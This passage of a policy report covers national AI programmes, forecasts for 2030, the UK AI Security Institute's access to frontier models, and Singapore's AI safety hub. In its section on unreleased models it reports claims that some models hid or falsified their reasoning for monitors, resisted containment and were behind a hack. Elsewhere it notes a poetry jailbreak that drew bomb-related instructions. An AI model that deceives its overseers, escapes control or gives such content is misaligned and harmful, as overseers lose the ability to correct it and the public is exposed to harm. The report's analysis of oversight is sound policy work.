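Both arguments are strong, but they are about different programmes. The older record probably understates how hard it is to build a leading AI developer, and probably overstates how hard it is for a country to get useful and fairly secure access to AI.

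### Eight predictions for 2030

The table applies the record to the main kinds of national AI programme. The confidence levels are inferences from a small and uneven set of cases, not measured frequencies. If they are about right, six of the eight predictions should hold. The predictions are for the end of 2030 unless the table gives another date.

| Programme | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
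|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | If they still rely mostly on private money, fewer than half of the planned 600,000 chips will be running | 70% | At least 300,000 are running |
| Hosted data centres | If foreign companies own or rent most of a country's AI chips, and it has no leading model developer now, it still won't have one | 85% | A locally owned company in such a country has one of the world's ten best models in an independent ranking |
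| National models meant to compete with the best | If a government outside the United States and China pays for most of a model, it will not match the leaders | 90% | Such a model enters the top three of an independent ranking |
| Smaller national models trained from scratch | If open-weight models keep improving, fewer than half of the 21 projects in the CNAS index will release another model trained from scratch in 2029 or 2030 | 75% | At least 11 of them do |
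| Shared research computers | If researchers get time free of charge, they will ask for more than most sites can provide | 75% | Most sites report spare capacity throughout 2030 |
| Talent schemes | If the university remains the main employer of its own graduates, fewer than half of MBZUAI's first 111 will have AI jobs with other employers in the UAE after five years | 80% | A full count in 2028 finds at least 56 |
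| Adoption programmes | If AI keeps getting cheaper, grants and advice will raise AI use by less than 15 percentage points among the firms they help | 65% | Most studies with a comparison group find a larger effect |
| Emergency reserves | If publishing is voluntary, no more than two of the ten largest spenders in the CNAS index will publish a test of switching essential services to a reserve | 75% | At least three do |

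The predictions are not independent. A discovery that made training a hundred times cheaper could refute both predictions about national models, and perhaps the one about hosted data centres.

The gigafactory prediction is based on the targets for student numbers in Singapore and Incheon and for Europe's share of the chip market, where governments achieved between 19 and 42 per cent of the gain they had promised. Confidence in the prediction is no higher than 70 per cent because governments have been better at raising investment than at turning it into market share. Companies are also interested, and Nokia, Telia and three other firms plan to bid for a gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

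Operators will have difficulty finding customers. Open Future reports that European data centre companies often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts pay back the investment faster. Gigafactories could reach the chip target by doing the same, which would refute the prediction but do little for Europe's independence.

For hosted data centres, the closest precedents are Singapore's drug industry and the Philippines, which assembled foreign companies' chips for decades without building a fab. Keeping a successful company is also hard. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million. A host that made foreign companies train local engineers, as Taiwan did, would have a better chance than the table suggests. Some hosts may try this, which is why the confidence is no higher than 85 per cent.

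The prediction about competitive national models has the strongest support. France's attempt to compete with IBM and Japan's Fifth Generation project both failed to produce a lasting commercial leader, and South Korea's A.X K1 used about 1/250 as much computation as a leading American model of 2025. Korea's success in steel, against expert advice, is a reason not to put the prediction's probability above 90 per cent.

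Smaller models are much cheaper, but training a second one from scratch usually costs at least as much as training the first. Each year there is also a better open-weight model to start from instead. A project that stops after one model may still have succeeded if its purpose was to give engineers experience, since they may now be using that experience to adapt foreign models.

Research programmes had the best record in Hufbauer and Jung's grading of American industrial policy. In Canada, researchers already needed more computing than their new AI computers could provide before the machines were ready. EuroHPC JU has shown that it can run large computers, and all of its operating machines were still among the world's 500 fastest in November 2026. But demand is high for anything free, so fully used machines would not prove that the research was worth the money.

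Talent schemes can lose the people they bring in. In the Philippines, more than half of the scientists who came home under a government programme left again. About 28 of MBZUAI's 111 graduates went straight to another employer in the UAE, and another 33 began doctorates there. Most of those 33 would have to stay in the country and find jobs outside the university for the total to reach 56, just over half. China started to keep its graduates once its companies had good work for them, and the UAE's new data centres might create enough jobs to do the same.

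Adoption programmes have the weakest historical basis of the eight. Bartik found that American business incentives typically change the decisions of at most a quarter of the firms that receive them. Many firms will start using AI without help. Advice could have a larger effect where lack of skills is the main obstacle, as it seems to be in Indonesia. A programme with a small effect might still be good value if it is cheap enough.

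No older hub programme kept a reserve as insurance, so the last prediction is based on governments' more general tendency to publish what they have spent or opened. Some countries will probably test their reserves in secret, which would be sensible if the results revealed a weakness, but taxpayers would then have to trust the government that the reserves work.

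## Where will the ability to test and secure advanced AI be concentrated?

A government that has paid for data centres and language models still needs to know whether the most advanced AI is safe, because that AI can affect its banks and hospitals no matter who built it. Testing it and acting on the results requires access to the strongest models (including unreleased ones), compute for research, specialist staff, and the authority to delay or change a release. A few American companies have most of the access, compute and staff. They share the authority with the US government, which used it several times in 2026.

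Having a lot of one resource doesn't make up for lacking another. Excellent university researchers can't test a model unless they can run it, and an official who can stop a release needs someone to explain the test results. The table shows roughly who had which resources in late 2026.

| Holder | Access to the strongest models | Compute | Specialist staff | Authority over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
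| Leading US developers | Full access to their own, even during training | By far the most | Large safety teams | They decide, unless the government steps in |
| US government | Reviews new American models early | National laboratories | A small civilian testing centre, plus security agencies | Strong but improvised |
| Chinese government | Chinese models, and foreign ones once published | State and company data centres | Spread over several institutions | Must approve chatbots for public use |
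| Britain's AI Security Institute | Most leading models, by agreement | Priority on public supercomputers | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| European Union | Can demand it for models on the EU market | Public supercomputers | Still building up | Can order a model off the EU market |
| Other national institutes | Mostly released models | Limited | Small teams | Usually none |
| Universities and non-profits | Mostly released models, a few others by invitation | Limited | Skilled but scattered | None |

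### The companies judge their own models

Developers test their models first and decide what the results mean. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is the safety document for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity and is only for approved users. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low", then released both versions. Those decisions may have been right, but Anthropic stood to earn money from the release it was deciding on.

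Outside testers work on terms the AI company accepts. METR (2026), the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, assessed how well Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR had 10 business days with the model and could see the model's written reasoning. But it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved it. METR took no payment, which helps its independence, but under these terms it could have missed a problem that Anthropic had also missed.

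The US government has much more authority over advanced AI than staff to test it. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation was due to receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain's institute gets about nine times as much. Yet in June the Commerce Department cut off all foreign users from two of Anthropic's models with a single order.

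In July the administration went further and began choosing which organisations could use new frontier models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Before July, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government. In October the president's new AI task force told developers they must report security incidents. Washington has built up this control through export rules, requests and announcements, so foreign governments can't easily predict what it will do next.

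Chinese regulators have a more formal power. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security review before offering a chatbot to the public, though the review mostly covers political content. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation and, if the risk is serious, restrict or withdraw them. The Commission can use these powers from August 2026, but it hasn't yet shown that it would take a popular American model away from European companies.

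Everyone else mostly tests models that are already public, which can still be useful. Academics in Italy recently got a model to give bomb-related instructions by putting the request into poetry, which needed very little compute. Open-weight models allow deeper work because researchers can examine and retrain the parameters. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A small institute can therefore study fairly recent capabilities without anyone's permission. But once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, a country also has only a few months to prepare before it appears in one that anybody can download.

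### What if the best models never leave the company?

Safety institutes were built around testing models before release, but developers may stop releasing their best ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debate inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

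Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not contradict these sources in their replies. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

It is reasonable for a company to keep a dangerous model internal, because fewer people can misuse it and the company could still sell narrower products based on it, for example for mathematics or drug research. But a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

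Keeping models internal would also leave outside testers with little to do. A government that can block releases could not use that power on a model that only writes the company's code and runs its experiments, even though the model might be helping to build a stronger one. The EU's powers mostly concern models on its market, so it is unclear how far they cover models used only inside a San Francisco laboratory. To oversee internal models, outsiders would need access during training, information about how the company uses each model, and a way to stop that use. METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed that a company can allow some of this, even if it then limits what the outsiders publish.

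### How Britain got access without owning a frontier developer

Britain, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), is the best example of a country gaining safety-relevant capability without a leading developer of its own. Google DeepMind is in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in Downing Street, and they told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. He announced the institute that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

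The government spent on people and testing instead of a national model. AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. By March 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

AISI can't match the AI companies' pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger offers for what some call a "tour of duty" in government. Civil service rules limit pay more than the budget does. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would cost £14.5 million, or 22 per cent of the annual budget, so AISI could afford to pay its specialists much more. It still couldn't outbid the companies, because each of the largest packages that Meta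 reportedly offered in 2025 was worth more than AISI's whole annual budget.

A job at AISI is easier to accept because it is in London. Someone who leaves can move to DeepMind, to the safety company Apollo Research or to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and stay in the country. The biologists Singapore recruited had few such alternatives when their funding became uncertain.

The companies cooperate partly because AISI is useful to them. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team tells companies what it finds so they can fix it. AISI also works with Britain's security agencies, which know things about cyberattacks and weapons that a private company would struggle to learn.

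Like TSMC, AISI doesn't compete with the companies it works with, so OpenAI and Anthropic can both show it their unreleased work. They might be less willing to share it with a government that also funded a serious competitor.

This approach worked very well for more than two years. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, and published findings within six days.

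### What AISI can't compel

AISI has no legal right to see a model, delay its release or require changes, so it depends on developers to offer access voluntarily. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but that version's safeguards block many of the dangerous requests that a safety tester most needs to try.

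Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American agencies had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. An official told Politico that this was policy "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request was not a legal order, but Anthropic appears to have complied.

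The administration reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say access returned after 17 days, measured from the news reports of the request to those of its reversal. Access returned 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. A delay that long would make a pre-release test pointless for most models.

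It is less clear how much AISI knows about how companies build their models. The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if the companies, which choose what to tell AISI, explain their general methods but withhold the details.

Parliament could require companies that do business in Britain to provide access to their models. This would help if a company were reluctant to share, but not much if the White House objected. If American law forbade Anthropic from sharing a model and British law required it, Anthropic would probably follow American law, because its headquarters are in the United States, and give up some British business.

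More money won't solve this problem either. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same plan included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also get up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits will probably let the lab do much more, but they make up as much as two-thirds of its announced support and could become unusable in a cut-off like the one in June.

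AISI's directors clearly don't think testing is enough. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they were highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on much more capable systems. AISI can give the government this sort of warning earlier and more credibly than almost anyone else, but it can't make an American company act on it.

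### The proposal for an AI risk hub in Singapore

Several years ago, before Singapore had an AI safety institute, a writer on an online forum proposed making the country a hub for people working to reduce risks from advanced AI. The writer thought the field had overlooked Asia. Singaporeans who cared about the subject tended to leave for San Francisco or London, and American or British immigration rules kept out some people safety organisations wanted to hire. The writer thought even one or two organisations in Singapore would give both groups somewhere to work, and had already suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, move there.

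The second part of the argument was that Singapore's officials were competent and respected in both Washington and Beijing, and that other countries often copied their policies. If they took AI risk seriously a few months or years sooner, they could persuade other governments, host negotiations and pay for research. The writer even thought Singapore might build human-level AI itself and absorb OpenAI.

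The writer considered three possible futures to estimate how much a thriving hub would reduce the risk from AI. "Transformative AI" here means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Future | Probability | Reduction in risk from a hub | Probability × reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives first, or mainly, in Asia | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| It arrives elsewhere, but a good outcome still depends on awareness of the risk in Asia | 40% | 20% | 8% |
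| Neither | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

The 16 per cent is a relative reduction, so the hub would cut a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to 8.4 per cent. One reader read it as a drop of 16 percentage points and objected that a fall from 50 to 34 per cent is very different from a fall from 99 to 83 per cent. The reader suggested measuring the change in bits of evidence instead, where each bit halves the odds of catastrophe.

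The arithmetic is right, but all six inputs are guesses, as the writer repeatedly admitted. The reductions seem very high for one city, particularly since the writer didn't compare them with what the same people could achieve in California or London. The estimate also assumes that the hub thrives. If it had a one in five chance of doing so and otherwise achieved nothing, the expected reduction would be 3.2 per cent. The writer considered the project "fairly tractable", but the record of Singapore's other hubs suggests attracting an organisation is easier than keeping its best people.

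Some readers doubted that enough people would want to move to Singapore. They pointed out that its law against sex between men, which was repealed in 2022, would put off some researchers even if it wasn't enforced. Salaries and colleagues probably matter more to most people, but a small field can't easily spare the candidates it loses for reasons like this.

### What Singapore became instead

Singapore's government has done more of what the proposal wanted than researchers have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute stayed in California, and the government decided not to build a frontier model. But in 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million, far less than AISI has.

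The institute has found work that doesn't depend on secret models. With partners abroad, it led a test of how well models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and American developers have less reason to check smaller languages. Like Singapore's language models, this testing fills a gap left by big companies.

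Singapore has been most successful as a meeting place. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people to discuss AI safety research. They included staff from leading American developers and academics from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The resulting Singapore Consensus set out research priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them once they are in use. The meeting was useful because scientists from rival countries agreed on what to study, and few other cities could have hosted them so easily.

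However, the Consensus doesn't oblige any company or government to do anything. Conferences and joint documents are the easiest things for a hub to produce, and it is hard to show that they led to any research. A better measure would be whether American and Chinese scientists start joint projects, or whether their governments later use the same definitions and tests in an agreement.

The government is more interested in immediate harms than the proposal's writer was. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) said Southeast Asian ministers were most concerned about abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks, and would lose interest if the discussion felt too theoretical. Starting with these harms could build habits of cooperation that help with larger risks later, but it could also take up the time of the region's few specialists. The larger risks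 are still on the agenda, since Teo expected systems of many interacting AI agents to be a prominent subject at a second scientific exchange in Singapore.

### Can a country make AI safe without building it?

Teo compares AI with aircraft. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but its airport could not thrive unless the country took an interest in how aircraft are made, maintained and guided in flight. She argues that a country that wants its people to use AI widely must likewise help make it safe. She rejects keeping everything at home, which she thinks is unachievable and "gives a false sense of security".

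The comparison with aviation works well for AI products used in Singapore. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Singapore, which builds no airliners, banned the aircraft from its airspace a day before the United States grounded it. Singapore could likewise ban an AI system from its hospitals, and developers would have some reason to listen if several large customers did the same.

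Aviation's approach works less well for the most dangerous AI. Singapore can keep an unsafe aircraft from crashing there by refusing it entry, but banning a model wouldn't stop someone in another country from using it to attack Singapore's banks. Aviation also has international standards, decades of accident investigations, and regulators who require detailed evidence from manufacturers before an airliner can carry passengers. AI has little of this so far. Most importantly, AI companies use their unreleased models every day, and these may be more capable and less reliable than the models they have released. Airlines have no similar practice.

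Countries that use AI without building it therefore have a lot of influence over the products they buy, but much less over what happens inside the companies that make them.

### Do national AI programmes spread oversight or risk?

Supporters of national programmes argue that these programmes spread expertise. Engineers who have trained a model understand how one can go wrong, and public supercomputers can run safety research as well as commercial projects. AISI, for example, has priority access to Britain's public computers. If only American companies had the skills and equipment to test models, the rest of the world would have to trust those companies' results.

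Critics reply that such programmes create more developers, some with little experience of safety, while the most important models stay in the United States. They prefer a few well-guarded companies to dozens of national ones.

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a country adds testers or developers. Suppose that each tester has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw, that each frontier developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and that all of them are independent. The chance of at least one success or accident among n of them is:

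1 − (1 − chance for each)^n

| Number | Testers: chance that at least one finds the flaw | Developers: chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 10 | over 99% | 18% |

The first few extra testers help a great deal, but the next seven hardly help at all. In practice, even the first few help less than this suggests, because testers who use the same methods miss the same flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. This saves them money, but each institute should also develop some of its own tests.

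The figures for developers are too pessimistic for most national programmes because they are calculated as if every new developer were as dangerous as OpenAI. National models such as South Korea's A.X K1 are far smaller efforts. If seven national developers each had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a serious accident, adding them to three leading companies would raise the total yearly risk from 5.9 to 6.5 per cent. And anyone who wants a powerful model with weak safeguards can already download a Chinese one. The critics' first argument is therefore weak for now, but it would become stronger if a national programme approached the frontier.

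Their second argument is much better. No amount of national computing power would have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. National programmes also spend little on oversight, and the CNAS index of sovereign AI projects has no category for it. Even Britain, which takes testing more seriously than most countries, gave its Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million to support British companies, more than seven times AISI's annual budget.

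A national AI programme spreads the ability to oversee AI only if it funds oversight directly. A government could reserve a tenth of the time on its public computers for safety research, and hire testers who don't report to the people promoting the national model. Most of the benefit would come from the computing time reserved for safety research, whether or not the country trained its own model.

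Keeping the strongest models inside two or three companies could give those companies and the US government abilities that nobody else can check or match. Employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. With fewer developers, secrets are easier to guard, but each developer's mistakes are more serious and outside testing is more important.

### What could middle-sized countries do together?

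If ten countries split the cost of an institute as large as AISI, each would pay £6.6 million a year, less than many governments spend on a single AI project. Countries already have some experience of pooling resources. AISI belongs to an international network of institutes that compares methods of measuring AI. Its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI behave as intended, had raised £27 million with its partners by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. The table sets out four ways countries could pool more.

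| Option | What members would gain | What it would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share AISI's test results | Early warning about new models | Developers' consent and secure handling of secrets | Washington can still delay access |
| Run a joint laboratory for open-weight models | Staff, compute and independence | Stable funding, a host country and a few thousand chips | Its models would be some months behind |
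| Set common conditions for buying AI | Some authority over products | An agreed test, and willingness to go without a model that fails | Doesn't reach models kept inside companies |
| Research how to verify an international agreement | Methods ready for a future deal | Long-term funding and trust from both Washington and Beijing | Of little use unless the two governments want a deal |

Sharing AISI's results would be the quickest option. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). But Britain could lose some of its own access to new models if it shared more widely. The White House was reluctant to let even a close ally test new models early, and developers might give AISI less if a dozen governments would read its reports. AISI could share warnings and testing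 methods widely but limit the technical details to a few people with security clearance.

A joint laboratory for open-weight models would depend least on American goodwill. Its staff could examine models' inner workings, try to remove their safeguards and develop defences, and members could divide the work by language or type of risk to avoid repeating tests. It would still need foreign chips, but recruiting staff is likely to be the main obstacle. The host should therefore be a city with other employers in the field. London has a clear advantage in this respect, though Singapore might be easier for Asian members to accept.

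Of these options, only common buying conditions would give members any authority. A small country that refuses a popular model mostly hurts itself, but a company would find it hard to ignore a group that included, say, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea. The members would have to agree on the test in advance and then stick to it while their companies complained that American rivals had better tools. Each would be tempted to let the others enforce the rule. A good first step would be to apply the conditions only to government contracts, where a new law may not be needed.

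Research on verification is a longer-term bet on finding ways for countries to check that others are keeping an agreement, such as one that limits training, without seeing all their secrets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an "honest broker" in technical areas like this because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Singapore has a similar advantage as a host. The work could seem useless for years and then become urgently necessary if Washington and Beijing wanted a deal.

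Burnham hopes to go further at the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would have independent experts check how developers manage risks, and would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The group includes both the United States and China, so a binding compact could cover the most important AI developers, but either country could refuse to sign. Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for developers, though his position seems to be shifting.

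Without such an agreement, the strongest unreleased models will probably still be accessible in 2030 only to their developers, their home governments and a few invited testers (about 85 per cent confidence). This forecast would be wrong if an American law guaranteed allied institutes early access, or if Chinese developers caught up while continuing to publish their best models. London is likely to remain the main centre of public expertise outside the United States and China, with Singapore a useful place for the two sides to meet.
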